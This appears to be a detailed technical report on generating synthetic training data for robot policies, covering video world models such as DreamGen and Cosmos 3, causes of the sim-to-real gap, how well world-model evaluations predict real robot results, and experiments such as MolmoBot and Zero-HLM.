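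The researchers also plotted success against the number of neural trajectories, up to 240,000 in total. Success rose log-linearly, meaning that each doubling of the data added about the same number of points. The boldest reading of "compute is data" depends on this kind of curve, although this one comes from simulated tasks. The trend held through the largest dataset, but each further gain of the same size took more computing. *GR00T N1* had reported an average gain of 6.6 points from 3,000 trajectories per task on the same benchmark, and DreamGen's 10,000 per task gave 7.3. The two experiments may differ in other ways, but more than tripling the data seems to have added less than one point.

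### Movements that nobody demonstrated

DreamGen's most interesting result is on tasks that had no robot demonstrations. The researchers trained a video model on 2,884 recordings of a GR-1 picking things up and putting them down in one laboratory. They then used the model to generate videos of other actions, such as pouring, ironing and opening a laptop. For each of 14 such tasks, they generated 50 neural trajectories and fine-tuned GR00T N1 on those alone.

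The average score rose to 43.2%, from 11.2% for a policy fine-tuned on the pick-and-place recordings. The score for hitting a keyboard rose from 0% to 90%, and the score for using a vacuum cleaner rose from 0% to 55%. Closing a lunchbox reached only 10%. These scores include partial credit. In the pouring task, for example, the robot got half a point for picking up the bottle, so its score of 55% does not mean that it poured successfully in half of the trials.

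The method also worked in ten new environments, where the researchers took starting pictures but recorded no robot data. Across 13 tasks, some familiar and some new, the average score rose from 0% to 28.5%.

DexMimicGen could not have produced these movements, because its output contains only pieces of an operator's recording. The video model could, because it was trained on internet footage of people pouring and ironing and could redraw those actions with a robot's arms. Computing power turned human video into robot data, but the new information came from the people who had filmed themselves. The method is therefore limited by what people have filmed and how well the robot's body can copy it.

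The method still needed real robot data. The video model and the inverse dynamics model learned from the 2,884 recordings how a GR-1 moves, and GR00T N1 had learned from thousands of hours of robot recordings before the experiment. People also had to arrange objects and photograph the starting scenes. Jang and colleagues describe their tasks as relatively simple and say they cover only part of the robot's range of movement.

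### Cosmos 3

GR00T N1's neural trajectories required one network to write the instructions and judge the clips, another to generate video, and others to label the actions. Cosmos 3, which Nvidia released in June 2026, is a single model that can do all of these jobs. Nvidia's paper *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes two released sizes, Nano with 16 billion parameters and Super with 64 billion.

The architecture is a mixture of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each layer has two sets of weights. One forms the reasoner, which reads text, images and video and writes text one token at a time. The other forms the generator, which produces images, video, sound and actions. Nvidia trained the reasoner first and copied its weights into the generator as a starting point.

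The two halves are connected through attention, the operation that lets each token in a transformer draw on others. Reasoner tokens can draw only on earlier reasoner tokens, while generator tokens can draw on both halves. If the instruction is to put the red cup on the shelf, the reasoner's interpretation of "red cup" influences every frame, but the half-finished video can't change the reasoner's interpretation of the instruction.

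Like GR00T N1, the generator learns to recover clean samples from noisy ones. For a clean sample x_0 and random noise ε, the noisy version is

x_σ = σ·ε + (1 − σ)·x_0

where σ is the noise level, from 0 to 1. The network sees x_σ and learns to predict ε − x_0. Subtracting σ times that prediction from x_σ gives an estimate of the clean sample. To make something new, the generator starts from pure noise and takes several smaller steps in the same direction.

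Actions go through the same process as video once they are tokens. Each action token represents the change between two consecutive video tokens. For a robot arm, Nvidia records how the hand has moved and turned relative to its previous pose:

change_t = inverse(T_(t−1)) · T_t

Each T is a pose matrix, as in DexMimicGen's formula. Moving the hand two centimetres forward gives the same result wherever the arm is in the room. The token also includes the gripper's opening or, for a human hand, the fingertip positions.

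The number of values needed to describe motion depends on the body. A car's motion takes nine, three for its change of position and six for its rotation, while a pair of human hands takes many more. For each type of body, Cosmos 3 has one matrix that converts these values into a vector of standard length (4,096 in the Nano model) and another that converts the model's output back. All bodies share the layers in between, so what the model learns from human hands can influence what it does with a gripper.

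The model's task depends on which tokens start as noise:

- With clean actions and noisy video, the model predicts what the robot's commands will cause.
- With clean video and noisy actions, it works as an inverse dynamics model and infers the commands.
- When both are noisy, it predicts commands and video together and can act as a policy, which makes it a world action model.

The three tasks seem to help one another. In a small experiment on pushing a T-shaped block, a model trained on all three had 72% less error in inferring actions than a model trained only on that task. Both models got the same number of training steps on inferring actions, but the combined model got three times as many steps in total.

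### What Cosmos 3 learned from

For pretraining, Nvidia filtered 3 billion raw videos and 7.8 billion images down to 348 million video clips and 767 million images. It added actions in a later stage, using 61,300 hours of video with matching motion data. Footage of people's hands from head-mounted cameras accounted for 41,300 of those hours, and driving for 10,000. Robots supplied 5,400 hours, mostly from AgiBot. The rest was ordinary video with estimated camera movements. The robot data includes failed attempts, which Nvidia kept so that the model would also learn what happens when a movement goes wrong.

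Cosmos 3 learned from more hours of robot recordings than the 3,289 used to train GR00T N1. A company that uses it to expand a small dataset also relies on all the recordings Cosmos 3 learned from.

Nvidia also trained Cosmos 3 on synthetic video. It made five datasets, totaling roughly a million clips, that show robots, traffic, people, warehouse accidents and colliding objects. The collision dataset contains falling dominoes, bowling balls and wrecking balls simulated with the PhysX physics engine. Physics simulators thus supply training data for a world model, which can then generate data for robots.

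To test whether these datasets helped, Nvidia fine-tuned copies of the pretrained Nano model on each dataset separately and on all five together. It scored the videos these copies generated on a benchmark in which another AI model checks quality and physical and semantic accuracy. With all five datasets, the overall score rose from 79.67 to 79.77 and the robotics score from 87.37 to 87.68.

Individual datasets had odd effects. The robot dataset raised the robotics score by only 0.23 points and lowered the industry score by 1.22. The dataset of digital humans raised the robotics score most, by 1.23 points, but lowered the score for videos of people. Every version scored lower on people than the original model did. *Cosmos 3* attributes this to simulators not reproducing the finer details of how people look and move.

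A large amount of simulated video made almost no difference to the average score. This may be partly because of the benchmark, since Nvidia says automatic scores become less informative as models improve. But even the small gains may come from longer training, since the unmodified model got no extra training. The experiment also scored generated videos but did not test whether any robot performed better.

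Nvidia also argues that the synthetic clips are useful because they differ from the pretraining footage. Their average similarity to the nearest cluster of that footage was between 0.59 and 0.71, compared with 0.80 for the footage itself. Nvidia concludes that they fill gaps in the web data. They may, but a simulated kitchen would also score as different if it simply looked artificial.

### New looks for old movements

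Developers can also use a world model to change how an existing recording looks. Nvidia's Physical AI Data Factory Blueprint, introduced in March 2026, does this with a chain of four tools. For example, a company with 500 recordings of a robot arm packing mugs, all made on the same bench under the same lights, could use it to vary the bench and lighting.

Cosmos Curator selects and labels the recordings. For example, when Nvidia prepared the Cosmos 3 data, software cut long videos into clips wherever the scene changed, removed near-duplicates and tagged defects such as split screens. Another model then described each clip by filling in a fixed form, because free-form captions tended to leave out details. Our company might end up with 400 distinct, captioned recordings.

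Cosmos Transfer changes how videos look. It first reduces each video to a control signal, such as the outlines of objects or a map of how far each point is from the camera. A model then generates a new video that follows the control signal and a written description, for example of a steel bench in dim evening light. Cosmos 3 can now do this too, with separate settings for how strictly it follows the outlines and the text.

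If the geometry stays the same, the arm moves as it did before, so the original commands are still correct and no inverse dynamics model is needed. Twenty new looks for each recording would give the company 8,000 trajectories, all with commands from a real robot.

Cosmos Evaluator then scores the new videos and discards the bad ones. OSMO, Nvidia's software for managing large computing jobs, runs each stage on whatever processors the company has available. Nvidia had already used OSMO to manage the cluster where it trained GR00T N1.

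The 8,000 trajectories still contain only 400 movements. A policy trained on them can learn to ignore the lighting and the colour of the bench, but it can't learn to pick up a mug that has fallen on its side unless an operator demonstrated it. Jang and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier work that used generative models to alter robot recordings, which is one reason they generated whole new trajectories.

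| Method | What is new | Where the commands come from |
|---|---|---|
| DexMimicGen | Positions of objects | An operator's movements, shifted and replayed in simulation |
| Cosmos Transfer | Lighting, surfaces and background | The original recording, unchanged |
| GR00T N1's neural trajectories | Objects, destinations and choice of hand | Estimates from video |
| DreamGen's new behaviours | The movement itself | Estimates from video, using a model that learned from other movements |

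The commands become less certain as the movements become more original. Transfer's commands come from a real robot that succeeded at the task, but no robot has ever carried out the commands for a new behaviour.

In November 2026, Nvidia published a version of the workflow that coding agents can run. A month earlier, Cedar News' *NVIDIA Cosmos Opens New Tools to Train, Evaluate and Deploy World Models* (2026) reported that the company was combining its tools for labelling, curating, augmenting and evaluating data under the name Cosmos Data Factory. According to a developer blog post by Nvidia (2026), this consists of five ready-made workflows and six skills that an agent can combine in other ways. The developer first prompts the agent to check the computing cluster and install the software, then describes the data to produce in a second prompt. In Nvidia's demonstration, an agent turns one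 picture of a warehouse into labelled videos of people falling.

Nvidia measured dataset assembly at up to 60 times the speed of traditional methods on a server with eight GPUs. A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *輝達推 Cosmos 數據工廠 實體 AI 訓練成本大砍逾四成* (2026), reports an output of about 130 labelled clips a day for rare driving scenarios, at $2.66 each. It also says that companies using Cosmos for visual inspection cut manual engineering work by 85% and detected 24% more of the real defects.

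These applications mostly involve recognising things. The five workflows produce driving scenarios, altered images of people or objects for search systems, videos with different weather and lighting, videos of rare events, and pictures of defects. Generated data is well suited to training a system to detect scratches, because the training requires only pictures and labels. Training a robot hand also requires correct commands, and none of the five workflows is designed to produce new commands.

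### Where the chain breaks

Jang and colleagues found that most of the problems came from the video itself. They checked this by replaying the estimated commands on a simulated copy of the GR-1. If the simulated robot moved as it did in the video but still failed the task, the commands were fine and the video was wrong.

Newer models are better, but their physics is still unreliable. The Physics-IQ benchmark gives a model the start of a real scene, such as a collision or flowing liquid, and compares its prediction with what happened. A score of 100 means the prediction matches the real footage as closely as two takes of the same event match each other. Cosmos 3 Super scored 43.8 when given a single picture, as neural trajectories are, and 59.7 when given the first three seconds of video. *Cosmos 3* reports both as the best results among the models it compared.

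Robot data is especially sensitive to such mistakes. Suppose a cup in a generated video slides into the robot's hand just before the fingers close. The video shows a successful grasp, and the inverse dynamics model correctly labels the arm's movement, but a real robot that copied that movement would miss the cup.

Transfer has a milder version of the same problem. When Nvidia changed the look of videos but tried to keep the objects' outlines fixed, the overlap between the new and original objects scored about 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match. Part of the mismatch probably comes from the software that traces the objects. But if a mug's handle has shifted by a centimetre, the robot's original commands no longer match the video.

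Action labels can also be wrong even when the video is right. A camera doesn't show how hard the fingers squeeze, and the hand often hides them from a camera on the robot's head. In DreamGen, the inverse dynamics model that labelled pouring and ironing was trained only on picking and placing. It probably still worked because short stretches of arm movement look similar in many tasks, but a twist of the wrist that is rare in the recordings would be harder to label.

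Better labels require more real data. With 30 demonstrations per RoboCasa task, GR00T N1 did slightly better with latent actions than with estimated commands. With 100 or 300, it did better with estimated commands, because the inverse dynamics model that produced them had more recordings to learn from. Companies with the least robot data will therefore get the least accurate commands, even though they have the most to gain from synthetic trajectories.

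Filtering should catch some of these errors, and choosing among several attempts helps. When Nvidia generated several videos for each Physics-IQ scene and used another model to pick the best, Super's score from a single picture rose from 43.8 to 48.9. But GR00T N1's filter checked only eight frames of each clip, or about one every 1.25 seconds, so it could miss a cup jumping into the robot's hand between frames. Its test was whether the robot had followed the instruction, and a physically impossible video can pass that test.

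DreamGen shows how far an automatic judge can differ from human judges. For the video model HunyuanVideo, GPT-4o judged that 38% of the clips of new behaviours followed the instruction, while people accepted 15%. At least three in five of the clips that GPT-4o passed would have failed a human check. For another model, Wan 2.1, the rates were close, at 72% for GPT-4o and 75% for people. Jang and colleagues emphasise that the automatic and human scores correlate at above 0.9. That makes GPT-4o useful for ranking video models, but filtering clips requires it to judge each one correctly.

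The risk grows if the judge and the generator were trained on similar data. In Cosmos 3, the generator started with a copy of the reasoner's weights, so if a company used the reasoner to check the generator's videos, both might make the same mistakes about how a cup tips over. The filter would then remove the obvious errors but leave the shared ones, and the policy would learn from those. Nobody has measured how often this happens, but Nvidia's paper *Cosmos 3* says that even the best automatic measures miss some failures. The text-to-video models it compared differed by about ten points when people scored them but by only about four on a similar automatic test.

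A physics simulator would provide a more independent check, because its errors come from different sources. It could replay the commands and reject any clip that shows the object ending up somewhere else. But someone would first have to model every object, which generated video was supposed to make unnecessary. Nvidia researchers are trying to automate that modeling too. GRAIL, which Docca lists among six finalists for the best paper award at the 2026 Conference on Robot Learning, uses world models to generate humanoid movements and includes a system for producing simulation-ready 3D objects and scenes.

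## Why robots trained in simulation fail in reality, and how the gap is measured

A policy trained in a simulator usually does worse on a real robot. The size of the drop is the sim-to-real gap:

gap = success rate in simulation − success rate on the real robot

Guo, Akinola and colleagues (2026), most of them at Nvidia, describe a large gap between simulation and reality in *SPARR*. They tested policies on ten tasks in which a robot arm pushes a part into a matching socket. The policies succeeded more than 99% of the time in simulation but averaged about 70% on the real arm, a figure estimated from how much a later fix improved on them. Factories typically require at least 95%.

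Nobody can build a simulator that matches the world exactly, but a policy that tolerates the differences will still work on a real robot. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) calls all these differences the "reality gap" and distinguishes them from the drop in performance when a policy moves from the simulator to the real world.

A policy that has learned to exploit a simulator's errors will fail in reality. An earlier Nvidia project, *IndustReal* (2023), tried to discourage this by giving policies more reward in situations where the simulator's predictions were more reliable.

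### Where simulators differ from the world

When robots handle objects, much of the gap between simulation and reality comes from how simulators model contact. Real materials dent under pressure, friction changes with sliding speed, and two surfaces can stick, slip and separate in quick succession. To save computing time, simulators usually assume that objects touch at a few points and obey a simplified friction law. As a result, a simulated hand may keep hold of something that would slip out of a real one. Developers can also enter the wrong friction or mass for an object, and both can change with use.

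Most simulators treat objects and robots as perfectly rigid. Real robot arms bend and vibrate under load, and their joints have some play. Newton can simulate cables and cloth, but someone still has to find out how stiff a particular cable is.

Motors are another source of error. A simulated motor often produces the requested torque instantly, while a real one lags and may not respond to very small commands. The manufacturer's firmware may also filter or limit commands in ways that customers can't inspect. On a walking robot, the battery voltage drops under load, so the motors may be weakest when the robot needs a burst of power.

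Delays add to these errors. If a camera image arrives a tenth of a second late and the hand is moving at 20 centimetres a second, the policy acts on a position two centimetres behind the hand's actual one.

Rendered images are often cleaner than real ones. Many simulators leave out lens flare, the skewing of fast-moving objects and the false readings that depth cameras give at object edges. They may add random noise of a fixed size, but real noise varies with distance, lighting, temperature and the surface in view. Depth images tend to transfer to reality better than colour images, so developers often train on depth instead.

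The gap also comes from things that developers left out of the simulation. Aljalbout and colleagues list worn parts, heat, debris, unpredictable people and safety software that stops an arm at a virtual wall. More computing power doesn't help with any of these until a developer adds them to the simulation.

### How half a millimetre stops a plug

Suppose a robot has to insert a plug into a socket with a tenth of a millimetre to spare, and its camera software places the socket half a millimetre too far to the left. In tests of a real camera system, Guo and colleagues found errors of up to one millimetre in each horizontal direction.

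1. The arm moves to the estimated position and lowers the plug, which lands on the rim of the socket.
2. The policy's inputs still show the socket directly below. If the robot can't sense force, it keeps pushing.
3. In simulation, where friction happens to be low, the plug slides half a millimetre and drops in. On the real robot, friction holds it on the rim and the force builds up.
4. The plug tilts between the robot's fingers. The policy assumes that the plug is still straight, so even if it now finds the opening, the plug enters at an angle and jams.

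*From Reach to Insert* (2026) describes the same build-up. Small errors in the part's position and the robot's grip add up, and contact then amplifies them into twisting forces and jamming.

The 3D model of a plug can also be wrong. In *Towards simulation-based optimization of compliant fingers for high-speed connector assembly* (2025), the simulator predicted the wrong contacts between parts, most noticeably for a USB plug. The paper attributes the errors to insufficient modelling and the complexity of the task.

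Force readings help a robot insert a plug because the direction of the force shows which side of the plug has hit the rim. *InsertAnything* (Ma, Meng and colleagues, 2026) trained policies entirely in simulation and tested them on real pegs of four shapes with only 0.02 millimetres of clearance. Policies with force readings succeeded in 75 of 80 attempts, compared with 45 of 80 for policies without them. Simulation was good enough to teach the correction, provided that the robot had a sensor to detect the error.

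### World models make different mistakes

A physics engine with the wrong friction value makes the same kind of mistake every time, and an engineer can find and correct the value. A world model has no friction setting to correct, and it can produce events that any physics engine would prevent. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, shows an object appearing from nowhere while the gripper is handling another. Errors can also accumulate, because the model predicts later frames from ones it has already generated.

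World models also tend to overpredict successful grasps. Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so the models are trained on few missed grasps. According to *DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model may therefore show an object rising even when the gripper has missed it.

To measure this, the researchers created 160 test cases by taking recorded movements from 54 tasks and changing where the robot's hand ended up. Three people then checked the videos that six models generated. They found physically implausible interactions in 54% of the worst model's videos and 16% of those from DreamDojo, an Nvidia world model.

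The first version of the researchers' own model failed in 48% of cases. They reduced this to 6% by training it further with a second network that scored its videos for defects. No robot had to carry out the altered movements, but people had to label the videos used to train the second network to detect defects. The researchers released labels for 44,900 videos.

### Ways to narrow the gap

The most direct remedy is system identification, which means measuring the real robot and adjusting the simulator to match. Engineers record a real movement, replay the same commands in simulation and look for the settings ξ (friction, masses, motor delays and so on) that minimise

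error(ξ) = (1/T) · Σ ‖simulated state_t(ξ) − real state_t‖²

where T is the number of time steps. The choice of movements matters, since a robot that stands still reveals little about its motors. The newsletter article *Randomize, Identify, or Dream* (2026) describes a method called SPI-Active, in which the robot seeks out movements where simulation and reality disagree most. It reduced errors in walking by 42% to 63% compared with passive measurement.

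System identification can adjust only the settings that a simulator has. If the simulator models a rubber gasket as rigid, no friction value will make it compress. Engineers sometimes train a network to predict the remaining error and correct the simulator's output, but that requires more real recordings. The match between simulator and robot also gets worse as the robot wears.

Domain randomisation requires no exact measurements. Each simulated robot gets different friction, masses, delays, lighting and so on, and training looks for the policy that does best on average:

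maximise over θ: E_(ξ∼p) [J(π_θ, ξ)] ≈ (1/N) · Σ J(π_θ, ξ_i)

Here θ stands for the weights of the policy π, ξ is one complete set of simulator settings, and p is the distribution the software draws ξ from. J is the policy's success rate, or its total reward, under those settings. The software can't try every combination of settings, so it averages over N samples.

Suppose three levels of friction are equally likely:

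| Friction | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 85% |
| Medium | 98% | 90% |
| High | 50% | 85% |
| Average | 66% | 87% |

Domain randomisation would select policy B, which is sensible if nobody knows the real friction. But if the real friction is medium, the robot loses eight points of success for robustness it doesn't need. Wider ranges usually make this loss larger, and Guo and colleagues warn that the resulting policies can be too cautious.

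Ma and colleagues randomised friction, the stiffness of the arm's controller, the reported position of the hole and the strength of the force signal. They also switched the force signal off in some simulated attempts so that the policy wouldn't rely on it too much. A policy can still fail if the real value of a property lies outside the chosen range, or if nobody thought to vary that property.

Training in several physics engines at once is a partial answer, because the engines make different errors. PolySim, another project the newsletter describes, trained a humanoid this way. But the engines may share some simplifications, in which case the policy would never encounter a simulation without them.

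Developers can also rebuild a real place in simulation. In *PolaRiS* (2025), a user scans a room, the objects in it and the robot, then assembles the scans into a scene for testing policies. The software uses Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small, fuzzy patches of colour and can draw it realistically from new angles. This mainly addresses differences in appearance, because a scan doesn't show how heavy a box is or how much force it takes to open a drawer. Each new room also needs its own scan.

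If these methods aren't enough, the robot can learn corrections in the real world. Guo and colleagues kept their simulation-trained policy and trained a second, camera-based policy to adjust its commands:

final command = simulation policy's command + learned correction

The researchers let the simulation-trained policy run until it had succeeded 20 times, then trained a correction policy on the real robot for half an hour. Success rates rose to between 95% and 100%. The correction policy could detect details missing from the design files, such as which way round a USB plug goes.

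Each task requires training time on a real robot. At half an hour each, a factory with 1,000 pairs of parts would need 500 hours of training, plus the time to collect the initial successes, unless the corrections carried over from one pair to another. The method also needs a starting policy that sometimes succeeds and a way to tell when it has. In these experiments, someone had guided the arm by hand to find each socket's true position. Much of the learning happened in simulation, but computing power had not replaced the final training on a real robot.

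### Testing policies without a robot

Developers also want simulators for testing, because real trials are slow. If a policy succeeds half the time, 100 trials are enough to estimate its success rate to within about ten percentage points, with 95% confidence. Narrowing that to one point takes roughly 9,600 trials.

A simulated test runs the same loop as simulated practice without updating the robot's policy, and a person or another model then scores the attempt as a success or failure. Because the policy may have learned entirely from real recordings, a simulator can be useful for testing even if nobody would train a robot in it.

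Nvidia's best-known result of this kind comes from *DreamDojo* (Gao, Liang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first trained an earlier Cosmos model on 44,711 hours of video of people, using latent actions in place of the missing commands, and then on recordings of the particular robot they wanted to simulate.

The DreamDojo paper compares real and generated attempts at one task, in which an AgiBot robot packs fruit into a bag. The policies were versions of a simplified GR00T N1.5 saved at different points in its training, called checkpoints. Each attempt lasted about 80 seconds and started from one of 20 scenes with different arrangements of fruit. People scored the real and generated attempts by counting the fruits that reached the bag, with five counting as 100%. Across the checkpoints, the average scores in DreamDojo and in reality had a correlation of 0.995, where 1 is a perfect straight-line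 relationship.

This result is strong given that the attempts were long and had many chances to go wrong. But it covers only one task, one robot and versions of one policy, and DreamDojo had trained on the same fruit-packing data as the policy. Gao and colleagues also say that success rates in DreamDojo are often higher than real ones, because the model doesn't reproduce subtle failures well. DreamDojo shows only one camera view, while many leading policies use several. According to *Randomize, Identify, or Dream*, no laboratory outside Nvidia had reproduced the 0.995 figure as of June 2026.

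Li and colleagues later compared six models and found that DreamDojo's videos followed the robot's commands least closely. This gives some reason for caution, although their test didn't repeat the earlier experiment.

Robots can also use DreamDojo while they work. In another fruit-packing experiment, five checkpoints proposed movements, DreamDojo predicted the result of each, and a separate network chose the best movement. In one group of checkpoints, this raised the success rate by 17% over the best single checkpoint, though the experiment used only ten scenes.

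Other researchers have tested their own world models. *RoboWorld* (2026) compared its predictions for eight policies with RoboArena, a leaderboard based on real robots, and needed only about 100 hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 GPU. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) tested six policies from the same leaderboard. *PlayWorld* (2026) used a world model trained on a robot's unsupervised play, and *Physical Canvas* (2026) used one that predicts touch as well as images.

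| Test | Policies and trials | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Checkpoints of one policy, 20 scenes of one task | 0.995 |
| *RoboWorld* | Eight policies from RoboArena | 0.989 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | Six policies, 90 sessions each | 0.983 |
| *Physical Canvas* | Three policies, 60 scenes for each of four tasks | 0.885 (average over tasks) |
| *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* | Eight checkpoints, 80 combinations of scene and instruction | 0.88 |
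| *PlayWorld* | Varied policies, 20 real and 50 simulated trials each | 0.877 |

These numbers can't be used to rank the world models, because the tests differ in difficulty. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, the model received the first image and each policy's whole sequence of commands. If those commands came from the real attempts, as the description suggests, the policies never had to react to generated images, and someone had to run the real robot first.

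The correlation also depends on the scoring method. *RoboWorld* reached a correlation of 0.989 with GPT-4o as judge and the project's own score. Counting plain successes instead lowered it to 0.901, and replacing GPT-4o with Gemini lowered it further, to 0.876.

### Why a high correlation can mislead

Correlation measures whether simulated and real success rates rise and fall together. For simulated rates x and real rates y, with averages x̄ and ȳ, the formula is

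r = Σ(x_i − x̄)(y_i − ȳ) / √[Σ(x_i − x̄)² · Σ(y_i − ȳ)²]

Suppose three policies succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time in simulation, but 45%, 40% and 35% of the time in reality. The simulated rates differ from their average by 10, 0 and −10 points, and the real rates by 5, 0 and −5. The numerator is 50 + 0 + 50 = 100 and the denominator is √(200 × 50) = 100. The correlation is therefore perfect (r = 1), even though the simulator overstates success by 40 points on average.

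Many papers also report the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, which measures how badly a simulator misorders policies. For each policy, researchers find the largest gap in real-world performance between it and any policy that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it. MMRV is the average of these gaps. In the example above it is zero, the best possible score, because the simulator puts all three policies in the right order. DreamDojo's MMRV was 0.003.

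A simulator can help developers choose a policy but be useless for deciding whether that policy is ready for a factory. Developers can't simply halve every simulated success rate, because the errors don't always go in the same direction. DreamDojo's rates were often too high, and both world models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks easier than they really were. Veo's rates were too low. Developers would need real trials to work out any correction, and it might not hold for a new task or a different kind of policy.

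High correlations are also easier to get when the policies differ widely. Early and late checkpoints from one training run may score tens of points apart, so even a crude simulator can rank them correctly. Developers more often have to choose between good policies that differ by only a few points.

Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, calculated how much a team could lose by trusting a simulator to pick the best policy for each task. None of the 51 correlations from eleven robotics papers guaranteed a choice within five points of the best. The highest correlation was also 0.995, though not DreamDojo's, and it still allowed a loss of 14.4 points. Veo's correlation of 0.88 across eight policies allowed a loss of at least 70 points, but its MMRV of 0.03 limited the loss to 24.

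These are worst cases for any simulator with the same score. Most simulators would do better, but some do lead to bad choices. In one comparison, results from SIMPLER, which recreates real robot tests in a physics simulator, had a correlation of 0.83 with real results. A team that used the policy SIMPLER ranked highest for each task would have lost 19.7 points compared with the best choices. Using the single best policy for every task would have lost only 9.7 points.

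A safer approach is to use the simulator to make a shortlist and then test the shortlisted policies on a real robot. Viola estimates that this would have saved between 21% and 100% of the real trials in seven of eight published robot tests. The estimate assumes that the published success rates were exact, but they came from too few trials for that. One of these tests ran each policy 50 times on each task, which was enough to guarantee only that the chosen policy's success rate was within 30 percentage points of the best. Narrowing that to five points would take about 1,000 trials of each policy on each task.

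## Experiments that train robots on synthetic data

Some policies that learned their movements entirely in simulation work on real robots. In March 2026, one of them beat a leading model trained on more than 10,000 hours of real recordings, though only at picking up and placing objects. More often, researchers mix simulated data with a few dozen real demonstrations. This usually helps, but the benefit depends on the task, the ratio of simulated to real data, and the amount of each.

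### MolmoBot

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, trained MolmoBot on 1.7 million simulated trajectories. *MolmoB0T* (2026) describes how a scripted planner produced them without human demonstrations. The planner gets the position of every object directly from the simulator. It rejects precomputed grasps that would cause a collision or that the arm can't reach, then carries out the task in phases such as approach, grasp, lift and place. If the robot drops the object, the planner starts again, and the recovery stays in the data.

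The software used about 94,000 simulated indoor scenes and varied the lighting, surfaces, friction and camera positions. The dataset is 5,704 hours long, took about 6,500 hours of GPU time to make, and cost $2 to $5 per hour of data. The researchers assume that a person produces about 20 minutes of usable data per hour of work, because of mistakes and time spent resetting the scene. On that assumption, one GPU produces data about 2.6 times as fast as one person.

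Although MolmoBot learned from simulated trajectories, it is built on Molmo2-4B, a vision-language model already trained on real images, video and text. During robot training, the researchers kept the image-processing part of that model fixed so that it wouldn't adapt to the simulator's artificial look. They suggest that the earlier training may explain why MolmoBot could pick up kinds of objects missing from its robot data.

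The researchers tested MolmoBot on a Franka arm in four rooms at two institutions. Each room had ten tasks, such as putting a mug in a bowl, and each policy tried each task three times, for 120 trials per policy. For comparison, they ran Physical Intelligence's π0 and π0.5 models, both fine-tuned on DROID, an open dataset with 350 hours of recordings from the same kind of arm.

| Policy | Robot data | Kitchen | Workroom | Bedroom | Office | All rooms |
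|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoBot | Simulated | 70% | 90% | 87% | 70% | 79.2% |
| MolmoBot without past images | Simulated | 87% | 77% | 67% | 60% | 72.5% |
| Copy of π0's architecture | Simulated | 53% | 60% | 23% | 50% | 46.7% |
| π0.5 | Real | 63% | 27% | 10% | 57% | 39.2% |
| π0 | Real | 20% | 3% | 0% | 13% | 9.2% |

MolmoBot's lead over π0.5 varied a lot between rooms. In the kitchen, the camera looked over the robot's shoulder, as it usually does in DROID, and MolmoBot succeeded in 21 of 30 trials against 19 for π0.5. In the other three rooms, MolmoBot succeeded in 74 of 90 trials against 28 for π0.5. Much of the lead probably comes from coping better with unfamiliar camera positions. That is an advantage of simulation, where moving the camera takes almost no effort, but it also means π0.5 might have done much better with the cameras placed as in its training data.

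To separate the effect of the data from that of the network, the researchers trained a network with π0's architecture on their simulated data. It succeeded in 46.7% of trials (the paper also gives 46.5%), compared with 9.2% for π0. Since the architecture is the same, the difference must come from training. Specialisation may explain part of it, because the simulated data covered only a few tasks, including those tested, while π0 had learned a much wider range.

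The researchers conclude that data explains MolmoBot's lead, but their own results show that the network matters too. They trained the version of MolmoBot without past images and the copy of π0 on the same simulated data for the same number of steps, yet the two success rates differed by 26 percentage points. The copy succeeded 56 times and π0.5 succeeded 47 times, a difference that could be chance. Simulated data was therefore enough to roughly match π0.5, but doubling π0.5's score also required a better network.

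In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained policies on 10,000, 25,000 and 50,000 simulated demonstrations of picking up objects. Success on the real robot rose with each increase. Using more kinds of objects improved results in simulation but soon stopped helping on the real robot, and adding more simulated environments made little difference. Each result comes from 30 real trials. The fivefold range in the number of demonstrations is too narrow to show what happens when compute grows by several orders of magnitude.

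MolmoBot did much worse at opening doors. A version trained on 429 hours of simulated door opening succeeded 77.7% of the time in simulation. On a real robot with two arms and a wheeled base, it grasped the handle in four of nine trials and opened the door in two. Hardware faults occurred in five of the trials, so the policy's true success rate is unclear. But it also had trouble with handles on the right side of the door, which were rare in its training data. More computing power could have generated many more of these doors, but someone would first have had to notice that there were too few.

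MolmoBot's training covers only rigid objects and ones with moving parts, such as drawers. The researchers say that cloth and tasks with a lot of contact are still difficult, and that reliable use may require recordings from the robot's workplace, including its failures and people's corrections. They expect simulation to greatly reduce the need for real data, but not to eliminate it.

### How many simulated demonstrations match a real one

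*Zero-HLM* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and real demonstrations more directly, using a Unitree G1 humanoid on three tasks that combine walking with handling objects. In the hardest, the robot carries a fruit basket in both hands, kicks a cabinet door shut and puts the basket on a stool.

The researchers first photographed the room with a smartphone. An AI agent then used the photographs to build a simulated copy of the room and its objects, which took about seven hours and $23. A person steered the simulated robot through each task 15 times, and software adapted these recordings to new positions, much as DexMimicGen does. The software also corrected the scene when the robot's walk ended slightly off target.

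The team then fine-tuned GR00T N1.7 on different sets of demonstrations and ran each policy 20 times per task on the real robot:

| Demonstrations per task | Successes in 60 real trials |
|---|---|
| 100 real | 28 (46.7%) |
| 100 simulated | 26 (43.3%) |
| 800 simulated | 40 (66.7%) |

In this experiment, a simulated demonstration was about as useful as a real one. By contrast, it took 150 to 500 of DreamGen's generated videos to match one demonstration. But Yang and colleagues had copied the actual room, objects and camera position, so their roughly one-to-one rate applies only to places that someone has scanned. They also replaced real data only in fine-tuning, since Nvidia had already pretrained GR00T N1.7.

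With eight GPUs, the software generated demonstrations only 1.8 times as fast as people could record them on the real robot. At the measured rates, 800 demonstrations took 9 to 19 hours, depending on the task. Only 25% to 34% of attempts succeeded in simulation.

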